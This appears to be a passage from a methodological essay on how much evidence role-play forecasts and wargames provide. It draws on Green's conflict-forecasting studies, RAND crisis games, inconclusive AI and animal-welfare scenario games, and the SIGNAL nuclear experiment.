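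Green gave the same material to other students, who predicted the outcome without playing ("unaided judgement"), and to game theorists, whom he asked to use their expertise. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines the results for all eight conflicts. The figures are percentages of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role play |
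|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek money from their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners divide revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to take over a rival | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers of a steel company consider building new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
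| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The averages come from 105 role plays, 354 student predictions and 101 predictions by 23 game theorists. Few people would have guessed the result. Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others with an interest in conflict how accurate they expected each method to be, and the median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role play.

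Role play predicted decisions more accurately than the game theorists did in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally likely to do better in each conflict, the chance of role play doing better in all eight would be 1 in 256.

The students who only read the material had the same information as the players, so the improvement probably came from the interaction. Imagining the other side's position doesn't seem to be enough. *Role thinking* (2011) collected 101 forecasts from people who thought about how each party would see the situation but did not play. Avin and colleagues, who cite this line of research in support of their own AI games, report that both experts and novices forecast terribly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Working out how several parties will keep reacting to each other is apparently too hard for one person.

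Even so, a single play was wrong 38 per cent of the time, in conditions that suited the method. Green got much better forecasts by taking the most common result among the groups that played each conflict. That result was right for seven of the eight conflicts. A long-range game that is run only once, as *Food Chain Reaction* was, produces a single result, so its organisers cannot use this method.

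The exception was the artists' conflict. The real government gave in to the artists' demands, but the most common role-play outcome was a similar one that fell short of meeting them. Running more groups would probably not have improved the prediction, because repeating a role play does not correct a mistake that most groups make.

### The criticisms

Several commentators thought that Green had chosen conflicts in which game theory was bound to do badly. In reply, Green looked up the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast, such as disputes over a shared resource, and added three new cases to match (the takeover, the pay grade and the Euphrates). Game theorists scored 39 per cent on the new cases, up from 26 per cent on the earlier ones, while role play scored 63 per cent on the new cases.

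A second objection is that the game theorists may not have used game theory, and this seems largely true. Five students who had taken game theory courses rated the game theorists' explanations from 0 to 10 for signs that they had applied the theory, and the average was 2.2. Green replies that he wanted to know what a manager would get by asking a game theorist for help, and concedes that nobody in his studies tested a formal model. The comparison with game theory is therefore weaker than it looks. But the comparisons with chance and with people who only read the material matter more for judging scenario games, and this objection doesn't affect them.

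The average also leaves out a ninth conflict, about a drug company's board and one of its products, in which the game theorists did better than role play, by 84 per cent to 76. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, excluded it because nobody played the consumers, so the parties did not interact. That reason is fair, and he had argued before Green's study appeared that role play suits conflicts with interaction, but the exclusion still helps the preferred method. With the ninth conflict restored, role play averages 63 per cent and the game theorists 37, and role play leads in eight conflicts out of nine. By luck alone, it would lead in at least eight about 2 per cent of the time.

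Armstrong also defended the study against complaints about its size. He left out one conflict at a time and found that role play's advantage hardly changed. He thought the remaining biases favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the role-players were students in a class.

Armstrong was not a neutral judge, however. He had collected much of the role-play data himself. He also expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so he told Green in advance, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. Armstrong disclosed all this, and it doesn't make the numbers wrong. But Green could find no comparison of these methods except his own and Armstrong's, and a sceptic would want one by somebody else. Green agreed in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that a replication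 by advocates of game theory would be valuable.

Another critic, Bolton, argued that role play depends on game theory because a designer needs it to set up the roles. His objection appears in *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of a commentary by Wright. Whether or not game theory is needed, Bolton was right that somebody has to analyse the conflict before anyone can play it. Green's studies used past conflicts, for which much of that analysis already existed.

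### Why long-run governance is harder

The researchers knew who the parties were in all eight conflicts. In the nurses' dispute, for example, they were managers, a union and a mediator. Designers of a game about 2070 have to guess who the parties will be, and as the previous section showed, adding or splitting one party can change which coalitions form. Avin and colleagues say that which organisations will matter for the future of AI is an open research question, but they still use evidence from conflicts whose parties were known.

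Players also chose from a list of three to six options. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was compiled after the conflict was over, so it always included the real decision. Whoever wrote the descriptions may have included the details that turned out to matter, perhaps without noticing. These advantages can't explain the whole result, since students who only read the same descriptions did barely better than chance. But they make the task much easier than forecasting a future in which nobody can list the possible decisions in advance.

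Scoring is harder too. Green asked five people to rate how well each option matched what had happened. In three of the eight conflicts, most of the raters thought no option matched completely. One complained that "a compromise is a subtle thing". If people can't agree whether a forecast of a nurses' settlement came true, they will have much more trouble judging a forecast that an international authority "held".

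Accuracy in predicting single decisions also doesn't imply accuracy about where a long series of them will end. Green's players made one decision about a dispute that was already under way, whereas a pathway game contains many decisions, each of which sets up the next. If a group had a 62 per cent chance of predicting each decision correctly, its chance of predicting five in a row would be 0.62⁵, or about 9 per cent. This is only an illustration, because some wrong predictions still lead to the same outcome and some decisions are easier to predict than others.

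Students also know something about conflicts over pay, since most people have argued about money, felt undervalued or had to give way to someone with more power. Wright suggested that role play works partly by making such experience seem relevant. He and Bolger had reviewed 20 studies of expert judgement and found good performance in six, poor performance in nine and mixed results in five. They concluded that experts do well when they judge things within their professional experience, in a field where good judgement can be learned. Weather forecasters, for example, can learn because they find out the next day whether they were right. Players in a game about governing the climate in 2070 have no experience of doing so, and they will not find out for decades whether their judgements were right.

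Writing for Knowledge at Wharton, Armstrong went beyond what he had tested and recommended role play for forecasting in the war on terrorism, a conflict with shifting parties and no agreed list of outcomes. Role play may well have been better there than asking an expert to guess. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), suggests a cheaper alternative, in which experts compare the conflict with similar past ones in a structured way. Their forecasts were right 45 per cent of the time. But long-run governance has few close precedents, so this method would also be less accurate there.

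### Knowledge or vivid experience?

In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued at RAND about a more basic question, whether a crisis game gives its players knowledge or only a vivid experience. They exchanged drafts through RAND's internal mail. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 as *Crisis games 27 years later* because he felt the issues were still relevant. The acknowledgements in a RAND memorandum on three crisis games list Jones as a principal contributor to the series and Levine as a participant, so both knew such games first-hand.

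Someone who spends three days playing the Soviet premier comes away feeling that he understands how the Soviets would behave in a crisis. He would probably feel just as sure if the game had ended the opposite way. His confidence depends on how absorbing the game was, so it isn't evidence that the lesson is true.

Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, defended the games. His best-known point is that nobody, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent with different assumptions may quickly show an analyst options that he could miss even after long study of his own list. Schelling had already written in 1961, in a passage Green quotes, that no straightforward analysis would produce "a comprehensive map" of the routes and outcomes latent in a problem.

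That is a good reason to use games for generating ideas, though it doesn't make the surprising move any more likely. The opponent has blind spots too. If all the players come from the same few institutions, their blind spots will overlap, and a danger that none of them can imagine won't come up in the game.

Green's results measure the accuracy of forecasts, so they don't settle the argument between Schelling and the doubters. A group that invented a new settlement still had to choose one of the listed options, and its forecast counted as wrong if the real parties had not thought of that settlement, even though the invention might have been the most useful result of the session. Green says he was not studying role play's value for generating strategic ideas. A planner can therefore accept both Schelling's argument and Green's figures, but the figures are not evidence that an idea from a game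 is probable.

Comparing crisis games with actual crises would be a fairer test of the doubters' case. Averch and Lavin (1964) made this comparison at RAND in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, examining the quality and number of decisions in games and how violence escalated. They had only three games, all about invented crises, so they could compare general patterns but not check whether a particular forecast had come true.

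### Remembering the hits

The Sigma games on Vietnam are a famous example of games whose outcomes seemed to come true. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran them in the 1960s, with senior officials among the players. In the second 1964 game, played in September, American bombing failed to make North Vietnam give up, and the United States was drawn into a larger ground war. The real bombing campaign began in March 1965, and American combat troops landed the same month. As in the game, the bombing did not make North Vietnam give up, and the ground war grew.

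The match between the game and the war is impressive because advocates of bombing hoped for a different outcome, so wishful thinking can't explain it. The reason for the match is less clear. If the control team already doubted that bombing would work, its rulings would have reflected that doubt, and an official could have got the same warning by asking the team. Playing may still have helped by showing how each failed step created pressure for the next, but the match alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

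One match between a game and later events doesn't show how often such games are right. A long game produces many events, and afterwards people remember the ones that happened. Suppose a game contains 40 independent developments, each with a 5 per cent chance of occurring in the following year for reasons unrelated to the game. The chance that at least one will occur is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. The Nasser quarrel in RAND's 1956 game and the Algerian rebellion in a game at MIT were more specific than that and may well reflect real insight, but nobody published a list of the players' other predictions.

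Before the New Zealand government split up the state electricity generator in 1999, a competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because they were so different from what they expected. One of Contact's managers later told Green, who opens his 2002 paper with the anecdote, that the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". The anecdote is a good reason to test role play but poor evidence that it works, because a manager whose role play had turned out wrong would have had no such story to tell.

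Armstrong reports a case that is harder to classify. He and a colleague used role play to forecast a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. The main forecast was that the two sides would agree, but they cancelled their contract. However, 42 per cent of the role-play forecasts had been for cancellation, against 12 per cent of the unaided ones, and Armstrong points out that such a high risk would have justified taking precautions. He has a point, though a method's supporters can always find some merit in a wrong forecast. The percentages are useful only because several groups played. With one group, the organisers would most likely have seen an agreement and had no warning of a cancellation.

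An organiser can guard against selective memory by sealing a dated list of forecasts when the game ends and publishing the full list later. For a game that runs to 2070, most of the forecasts could not be checked for a long time, but those for the first few years of the scenario could be checked soon.

### Errors that players bring with them

In *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), Weuve, Perla and colleagues catalogued the ways professional military games go wrong. They came from the Naval War College and CNA, which later designed *Food Chain Reaction*. They divided a game into ten elements, from its objectives to its audience, and looked for possible failures in each. One element is the participants, who include controllers and observers as well as players. It can cause trouble when one person fills two of these positions at once, for example when the facilitator of a small game also plays China.

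Weuve and colleagues define failure more narrowly than a reader might expect. They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and they call anything that prevents this a "pathology". One objective they discuss is winning support for a military doctrine. A game that did this would count as healthy even if the doctrine was bad and no real enemy would behave like the players, although they warn that a healthy game can still have harmful side effects. Readers therefore need to know a game's objective to understand what its success means. The catalogue of pathologies started from failures that its contributors remembered, and they describe it as a beginning rather than a scientific study.

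The most obvious source of error is that players differ from the leaders they represent, but Green's results suggest that this matters less than one might expect. In some of the steel company groups, he gave the chairman's role to students who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial roles to students who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups reached the right decision, compared with five of the nine groups in which he assigned roles at random. There were too few groups to rule out a moderate effect, but the students assigned at random did reasonably well.

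Role-playing probably predicts decisions in ordinary disputes because people's situations largely determine how they act. Almost anyone in the position of a striking nurse will want more money and worry about losing pay. It would be risky to assume the same about a president deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon or shut down an AI system, because the decision could depend on that person's temperament. The players who doubted that they could portray Chinese officials in Intelligence Rising had a problem that Green's students mostly didn't face.

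Players also act **without real stakes**. Some of Green's students received 25 New Zealand dollars for taking part, but nobody stood to lose a job or a company. Armstrong cites a review of ten studies that found little evidence that paying people makes their forecasts more accurate. But the review covered rewards for correct predictions, not how people would act if their decisions had real consequences.

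It is unclear in which direction low stakes distort play. A player may take a gamble that no real leader would consider, because losing makes a better story than sitting still. But people can also take trivial stakes very seriously. In one classroom auction for a dollar, where the second-highest bidder also had to pay, bids had reached $3.10 when the experimenters stopped it. Organisers could correct for a consistent bias, such as players always being too bold, but they have no correction to apply when players are reckless in one game and stubborn in another.

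Players' willingness to accept a game's premises is another source of error. Weuve and colleagues borrow the term "magic circle" for the special time and place in which players accept a game's rules. A game cannot work without that acceptance, but players who agree to act as if superintelligence will arrive in nine months have no reason, while playing, to ask whether it will. They may keep accepting the premise after the session, which is one reason to discuss afterwards what they found implausible.

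The worst error in long-range games may be that players carry present interests into a distant future. People quickly adopt the outlook of a role. Green cites an experiment in which researchers told half the participants that they were the complainant's lawyer in a legal dispute and the other half that they were the defendant's. After reading the same documents, the two groups disagreed about what a fair judgement would be. In another experiment, people made different forecasts from identical figures depending on whether they were "cost analysts" or "sales analysts".

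This bias makes a game about a present-day dispute more realistic, because real lawyers have it too, but nobody knows what the bias should be in a game set in 2070. The invented geoengineering game described earlier assumed that Russia would want no cooling, which fits the common picture of a cold country that exports oil and gas. By 2070, however, thawing ground might have wrecked Russian cities and pipelines, and Russia might want more cooling than India. A player told only to "be Russia" will probably defend the interests of today's Russia, and several groups of players may agree with each other for that reason. Designers can test how much the result depends on those interests by telling some groups that Russia fears warming and others that Russia welcomes it.

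## What does an inconclusive game show?

An **inconclusive game** is one that ends without reaching any of the outcomes its designers wanted to tell apart. This can happen even when players portray their parties faithfully, and long-range games are prone to it because they compress years of bargaining into an afternoon. The organisers may report that the parties failed to agree, but people use that phrase for at least four different endings, and only one of them provides much evidence about the parties.

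### Four endings that look alike

An inconclusive game often shows that time ran out. In the US Army War College's 2012 game, an American-led coalition fought its way to refugee camps in a fictional country to deliver aid. The organisers ran out of time before either side had won or given up. According to Breaking Defense, the coalition never entirely defeated the local militants, and play stopped with US troops in the middle of a conflict that threatened to spread across the region.

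In a **deadlock**, the parties have time left, but none will make an offer the others would accept. This is the most informative of the four endings because it depends on what the parties want and can do. The Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* describes a game about the war in Ukraine in which neither side could gain a decisive advantage by attacking. All the teams predicted an indefinite stalemate unless there was a negotiated settlement. However, they could only predict such a stalemate, not play it out, and the organisers found that they had started with a flawed assumption about Russia's prospects. When a deadlock rests on estimates of each side's strength, errors in those estimates make the result less reliable.

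Some games are inconclusive because **the control team could not decide** what had happened. When the players representing the public in *The Endgame* launched a coup, nobody worked out whether it succeeded. This can happen when the rules don't cover a situation, or when the referees disagree or have no time to think. Such an ending shows a gap in the rules and isn't evidence about whether governments would agree.

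Finally, an inconclusive game may mean that **nobody had defined success**. The AI game that ended in 2035 left a mostly contented population and an artificial general intelligence that might or might not be safe, so it could count as a triumph or a disaster. Weuve and colleagues warn that designers may not tell players about goals that seem like common sense. One of their examples is a team that wins its game by starting a global war.

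| Ending | What an observer would see | What the organisers should look at |
|---|---|---|
| Time ran out | The parties were still making new offers | The number and length of the moves |
| Deadlock | The parties repeated their positions with moves to spare | The interests and resources in the briefing |
| The control team could not decide | Players were waiting for a ruling | The rules |
| Success was never defined | Players disagree about whether they succeeded | The stated outcomes |

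One run can combine several of these. A short game can also hide a deadlock, because the parties may have nothing left to offer when time runs out. Organisers can often tell the difference by asking each team, before anyone leaves, what it would have done next.

A game that stops halfway can be better evidence than one with a clear ending, because the people running the game may have forced that ending. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) explains that in games with free judgement the control team sometimes decides which situation the game must reach, then works backward to what must have happened. He thinks that such games can reveal flaws in a plan but can't show who would win. In an earlier essay, which Weuve and colleagues reprint, he notes that a military game has a fixed number of days, whereas chess continues until the game is finished. When time gets short, the directors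 of a military game almost always skip ahead to the phase they need, and the umpires have to assume decisions that no player made. Reports rarely if ever mention this.

### Stopped by the clock

Statisticians call an observation **censored** when a study ends before the event researchers are waiting for. If a patient is still alive at the end of a five-year trial, the researchers know that she survived for at least five years but not how much longer she will live. Similarly, a game that stops after four moves without a settlement shows only that no settlement came within four moves, not that the players would never have reached one.

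Suppose that parties who haven't yet settled have a 15 per cent chance (an invented figure) of doing so in each move. The chance that a four-move game ends without a settlement is 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent. With twenty moves, it is 4 per cent. The parties and their interests are identical in both games, so the difference is due only to the number of moves.

Real negotiations can also look like failures for a long time. The first strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969 and produced signed agreements in May 1972, so an observer who stopped following them after two years would have recorded no settlement.

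Why play stopped also matters. If the control team likes to finish at a dramatic moment, its runs will tend to end on the brink of war, even when the parties would have backed down an hour later. Fixing the number of moves avoids this, but players may then know which move is last. Rubel observes that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, partly because no lives are at stake and partly because there is no "tomorrow" to provide for after the last move. Escalation in the final move is therefore weaker evidence than escalation in the middle of the game, when players still had to live with the consequences.

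### How much one unclear ending should change anyone's mind

Suppose a planner wants to know whether a conflict has a stable settlement, meaning terms that all the parties would accept and keep. Before the game, she thinks there is an even chance that one exists. She estimates that the game would end inconclusively 70 per cent of the time if there is no stable settlement, and 50 per cent of the time if there is one. These numbers are illustrative, though the 50 per cent estimate is close to the 52 per cent in the four-move example.

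The first figure is below 100 per cent because a game can end clearly even when no stable settlement exists. The parties might go to war, for example, or sign a treaty that lasts until the game ends but would not have lasted much longer.

Now imagine 200 conflicts, of which 100 have a stable settlement and 100 don't. If somebody runs the game once for each, 70 of the hopeless conflicts end unclearly, and so do 50 of the others. Of the 120 unclear endings, 70 come from conflicts with no stable settlement, which is 58 per cent. In symbols:

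P(no settlement exists | unclear ending) = (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

A day's work should have moved the planner's estimate from 50 per cent to about 58. She would be unwise to abandon a negotiation over such a small change.

The result depends on how different the two estimates are. If both were 70 per cent, she would learn nothing from an unclear ending. If the game gave players enough moves to find a settlement 90 per cent of the time when one exists, only 10 of those 100 conflicts would end unclearly, and an unclear ending would raise her probability that no settlement exists from 50 per cent to 88.

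To conclude from one failed game that agreement is impossible, one must assume that the players would almost certainly have found any workable terms. That assumption is doubtful even when the designers think the terms are obvious. In the exchange at RAND in 1964, Schelling compared the problem to a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it can't judge how hard the face is to see, because he can't stop seeing it, so he has to show the picture to somebody else. Likewise, a designer who knows of a possible treaty has to watch other people look for it to learn how hard it is to find.

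### What repeated runs rule out

Several runs without a settlement are better evidence than one. If an outcome occurs with frequency *p* in a game, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to set an upper limit on *p* is to find the frequency at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher frequency would make its complete absence quite surprising.

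| Runs in which the outcome never appeared | How frequent it could still be (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 43 | 7% |

A single run rules out almost nothing. An outcome that the players didn't reach could still happen in up to 95 per cent of runs. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the organisers would need 299 runs without the outcome, and nobody is going to hold that many with human players.

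Four runs are better evidence than one, but they still leave a lot of uncertainty. In the four runs of *Robot Insurgency* that Smith and colleagues report, every group came to favour cooperation with other countries, including China. That result is still consistent with about half of all the groups that might play the scenario rejecting cooperation.

The 43 runs of Intelligence Rising set a much tighter limit. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, so if the runs were independent, a delay would happen in at most about 7 per cent of them. But the facilitators exchanged lessons, so the runs count as fewer than 43 independent observations. The calculation should also include only runs in which the outcome could have happened. For example, if players signed a treaty in only four of the 43 games (an invented number) and all four treaties broke, the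 limit on how often a treaty survives would be 53 per cent rather than 7.

These limits apply only to the game. Suppose the rules don't allow a third country to mediate. A thousand runs without successful mediation would give a limit of 0.3 per cent, but that result would only reflect the rules. More runs give a more precise estimate of what the game produces, but they don't correct errors in its design.

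### The AGI and animals game

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the result of a game about animal welfare and AGI that 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. Sentient Futures, which works for the welfare of all sentient beings, ran the game to test whether the movement's strategies would survive rapid AI progress and international tension. Pairs of players represented governments, AI laboratories, meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media. They played four rounds in three hours.

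The scenario opened in January 2029, under a JD Vance administration in the United States. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. After the second round, the players learned that American laboratories had developed AGI. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and China made more of its own chips and got components from Europe. The parties agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed. China began stockpiling food in case of war, and when play stopped after the final round, the signs pointed strongly towards a third world war.

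The game ended before it was clear whether the two powers would fight, return to the pause or remain in a standoff for ten years. Sentient Futures adapted the game from the AI Futures Project's exercise. If each round again represented a few months, as in the session Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the whole game covered about a year.

The collapse of the pause is different because it happened during play. It shows that these players could agree on a pause and then fail to keep it. A planner would most want to know who broke it and why. Inspections might be the remedy if a government secretly cheated, but they would be no use if the players lost interest in the pause or a referee ruled that it had failed. Sentient Futures devotes one sentence of its account to the pause.

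The animal version was also played at an earlier event, and one participant found it striking that both runs ended with the United States and China escalating and animal welfare sidelined. The organisers also report that all their runs ended this way. If the two runs were independent, and the planner's estimates of 70 and 50 per cent applied to both, two unclear endings would raise her probability from 50 per cent to 66. If the second run was bound to end like the first, it would add no evidence, and her probability would stay at the 58 per cent she reached after the first.

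There are several reasons to think that the runs had much in common besides the way the world works. The same organisation adapted both from an exercise about a race to build superhuman AI, which gives the great powers a prize to fight over and little time. The Warsaw game also opened with China already promoting a technology that the United States would want to resist. The players had more expertise in animals and food than in diplomacy, so they may have found it easier to imagine how two rivals start a war than how they avoid one. Sentient Futures says that if it ran the game again, it would make players direct more of their actions towards animals and fewer towards the AI race, which suggests that the organisers also thought the race had taken up too much of the play.

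The ending could still be realistic. Great powers do put security ahead of animal welfare, and a real war scare would probably push animal welfare off the agenda. But a second run from the same template can't show whether the outcome reflects how governments behave or how the template was designed. A better test would be a game in which AI advances slowly or the two powers begin with a working treaty. If that game also ended on the brink of war, the template's design would be a much less plausible explanation.

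Rubel gives an example of how similar results from different games can mislead. Several ships of the same type sink in two games, which makes the type look vulnerable. In one game, the umpires were studying the ship and worked out its defences carefully. In the other, they were studying how commanders handle information, so those sinkings add little evidence that the ship is vulnerable.

### Does failure show that agreement is impossible?

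Tritten and Masterson write that a single game "cannot objectively prove or disprove anything". They see this partly as an advantage, because it makes a game less threatening than a paper or a briefing and lets officials talk about what their team did without exposing themselves to personal criticism. In their example, a game can't prove that moving US forces from one theatre of war to another would make a strategic difference, but players can learn what the decision depends on.

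A game that proves nothing can still be weak evidence, as the planner's shift from 50 to 58 per cent illustrates. A single run can also refute a claim that players would never do something. If an expert says that no player in China's position would ever sign a pause under these rules, and one does, the expert is wrong about the game.

One agreement shows that agreement is possible in the game, but no number of failures can show that it is impossible. An agreement is still only one possible outcome. Phillip Pournelle, a retired naval officer who designs wargames, says in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game* that one well-designed game predicts "a" future, not "the" future.

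It is easy to make the same mistake about strategies. A campaign that takes five years to change a law will look useless in a game that covers one year. A participant in Warsaw said that the movement's normal tactics had lost all their power and had no time to work, and that the chance to influence the future of animals was disappearing quickly. The organisers draw a similar lesson about public pressure. They may be right, but they chose the pace of the scenario and stopped after four rounds, so the game ended before the outcome of the campaigns was known, just as it did with the peace talks.

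Organisers should therefore word results carefully. Levine warned in the RAND exchange that if readers can mistake a game's result for a confirmed policy conclusion, there is a good chance they will. For example, a minister is less likely to misunderstand "the parties reached no settlement in four rounds" than "the talks failed".

### What an unfinished game is still good for

An inconclusive game can still be useful. The Army War College's game had no ending, but its organisers learned a good deal about moving an army by sea. The enemy attacked the few large ports and airfields that could handle American transports, so the players tried to land a brigade at fishing villages and on beaches instead. They had to charter two cruise liners because the military had few ships that could carry large numbers of troops. Some civilian ships turned back when the enemy mined the sea lanes. The players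 also needed floating platforms to unload at sea, but budget plans funded only three, and a second imaginary war in the Pacific needed some of those too.

None of this depends on who would have won the war, and anyone can check the number of platforms in a budget without playing a game. That is a good way to sort the results of an unfinished game, because a finding that people can check elsewhere holds up even if the plot was absurd. Rubel gives a similar example from a game about domestic disasters, in which a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive without a formal request, and its officials could act on that the same week.

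The Warsaw game also exposed overlooked obstacles. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and briefly had some success. Once the company had AGI, it no longer needed them, and the government ordered it to fire them. It is uncertain how soon AI could replace such workers in reality, but the game raised a useful question about how long their bargaining power would last. Some advocacy groups in the game also lost their tax-exempt status, which the organisers think would devastate the real animal movement. A charity can work out now how long it could operate without tax exemption, even if it finds the game's third world war implausible.

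A game can also reveal a missing rule, either in its own design or in the institution it represents. In a Warsaw game, welfare groups and meat companies began to agree on how to measure animal welfare on AI-run farms. The work slowed because no law, enforcement body or retailer commitment required anyone to use the measurements. A real agreement might well have the same gap.

Third, an unfinished game can supply a possibility that nobody had considered. In one game, when the European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. One pair of players choosing this once is little evidence that China would do it. But an advocate who had thought only about campaigning inside China now has another option to investigate.

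Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at CNA, argues in Seapower that losing teaches more than winning. A winning team has found one sequence of events that leads to success, and every step would have to happen the same way again, while a losing team has found out how its plan can fail. This is mostly right, but luck can also cause a loss. Rubel describes a board game in which a small force beat a larger fleet by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand, so the loss taught the players little about their fleet.

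### Planning for an unclear ending

Designers can make unclear endings rarer and more useful, and the easiest way is to define the outcomes beforehand. In the invented geoengineering game, the designers wrote down what would count as the arrangement holding. They should also define failure (for instance, a party leaving) and deadlock (two moves in a row without a new offer), and name the person who will decide doubtful cases. Any other ending counts as unfinished. Otherwise, organisers may choose a description afterwards to fit the ending they got.

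Organisers should also **collect the players' views during the game**. Tritten and Masterson had players write majority and minority answers to the main questions early on, with their reasons, and revise them as play continued. If time runs out during a negotiation, the organisers then still know whether the teams were becoming more hopeful and what divided them. One contributor to the catalogue by Weuve and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless somebody collects it immediately. For the same reason, umpires should write down the assumptions behind each ruling when they make it.

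Organisers can address censoring by playing extra moves. They can keep the last hour free, or bring the same people back for a second session that starts where the first one stopped. Rubel recommends that institutions plan for this by letting some games end early and scheduling other games to continue them. Players' time is limited, so it is better to extend the runs in which the parties were still making new offers than those that were deadlocked. If nobody can come back, the teams can write down their next move, but this is a weaker substitute because no opponent will answer it.

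A longer game isn't always more useful. A player who had tried a 90-minute AI game and the AI Futures Project's exercise, which took more than six hours, thought they had learned about as much from the short one. Several short games may well be better than one long one for finding ideas, but anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from how a game ended needs the extra moves of a long one.

Finally, designers should **check that the game can produce a settlement at all**. Laboratories do something similar with a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance they are testing for. If the result is negative, the test is faulty. A game designer can write a treaty that every party ought to be able to accept under its briefing, then ask test players to try to keep it. If it collapses, the designer needs to find out why before the real players arrive.

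A single number may cause the result, such as a chance of being caught so low that every player does better by cheating. Players would then break their promises in one real run after another, and the organisers might blame human nature in their report when they should have changed the number.

Such settings can go unnoticed for years. Rubel recalls a large game for war college students in which umpires used a computer model to judge battles. The students playing the American air commanders kept complaining about the results, so the staff investigated and found that the model gave American aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, a figure from before modern night-vision equipment. If a similar error made peace talks fail, players who expected them to fail might not object, and the staff might not find it.

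The opposite check is also worth running, with a briefing so hostile that no sensible government would sign the treaty. If the test players sign anyway, they are probably being polite to each other, and a settlement in the real game would be as hard to interpret as a failure to reach one.

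## Can repeated or machine-played runs supply stronger evidence?

In an **experimental wargame**, organisers run a game many times in two or more versions that differ in a single feature, and randomly assign players to versions. If a coalition forms much more often in one version, over enough runs to make luck an unlikely explanation, the feature probably caused the difference.

Suppose the designers of the invented geoengineering game want to know whether India keeps to the agreement more often when flight records are public. If they ran the game with secret records in spring, mostly with students, and with public records in autumn, mostly with diplomats, they couldn't tell whether the records or the players had made the difference. Tossing a coin to decide which version each group plays tends to spread students and diplomats across both, along with differences the designers haven't thought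 of. Brody's seventeen runs on the spread of nuclear weapons had no such comparison group.

In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) add that researchers must be able to repeat such a game and record what players do with as little interpretation as possible, and that nothing in the game should push players towards the expected answer. Their game therefore uses fixed rules instead of a control team.

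Changing only one feature of a game between runs is hard. Bartels (2017), a game designer at RAND, notes in *Adding Shots on Target* that someone who repeats a game after a year may need to add players, update the scenario and fix the rules.

### SIGNAL

Letchford and his colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, and several American research laboratories, built SIGNAL to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as low-yield bombs. Some strategists think these weapons help prevent war by making threats more believable, while others think leaders would be more willing to use them. Historical evidence is scarce because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

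Three people play the invented countries Green, Purple and Orange, usually through a web browser. In each of five rounds, they mark the places where they might act, lay cards face down and negotiate, then play some of the cards. They score points for infrastructure, for resources and for keeping their territory. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In the control version, their weapons are all high-yield bombs that each destroy six hexagons of the map. In the other version, both also have a low-yield bomb that destroys one hexagon and a weapon that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

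The designers invented the countries because, in early tests, a superficial resemblance to a real country changed how people played. They even avoided having a red country. Telling players to "be Russia" would probably have a similar effect.

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 games, 209 of them in the control version. The odds of nuclear use were 2 per cent higher in the version with tailored weapons, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's regression implies that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games in both versions.

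Tailored weapons may still make a difference, because even 425 games rule out only a large effect. Within the margin of error, they could make the odds of a game going nuclear from a third lower to 57 per cent higher. If 73 per cent of games go nuclear without tailored weapons, the rate with them could be anywhere from about 64 to 81 per cent.

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, asking them to advise the leader of a fictional country in a crisis. Here tailored weapons made a big difference, with about 33 per cent of respondents recommending nuclear use without them and 64 per cent with them. One likely reason is that respondents faced no retaliation, whereas a player who drops a bomb in the game usually has two opponents with turns still to come. Another is that respondents could choose as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options. When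 Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A planner who ran only the survey would still have been much more worried than one who ran only the game.

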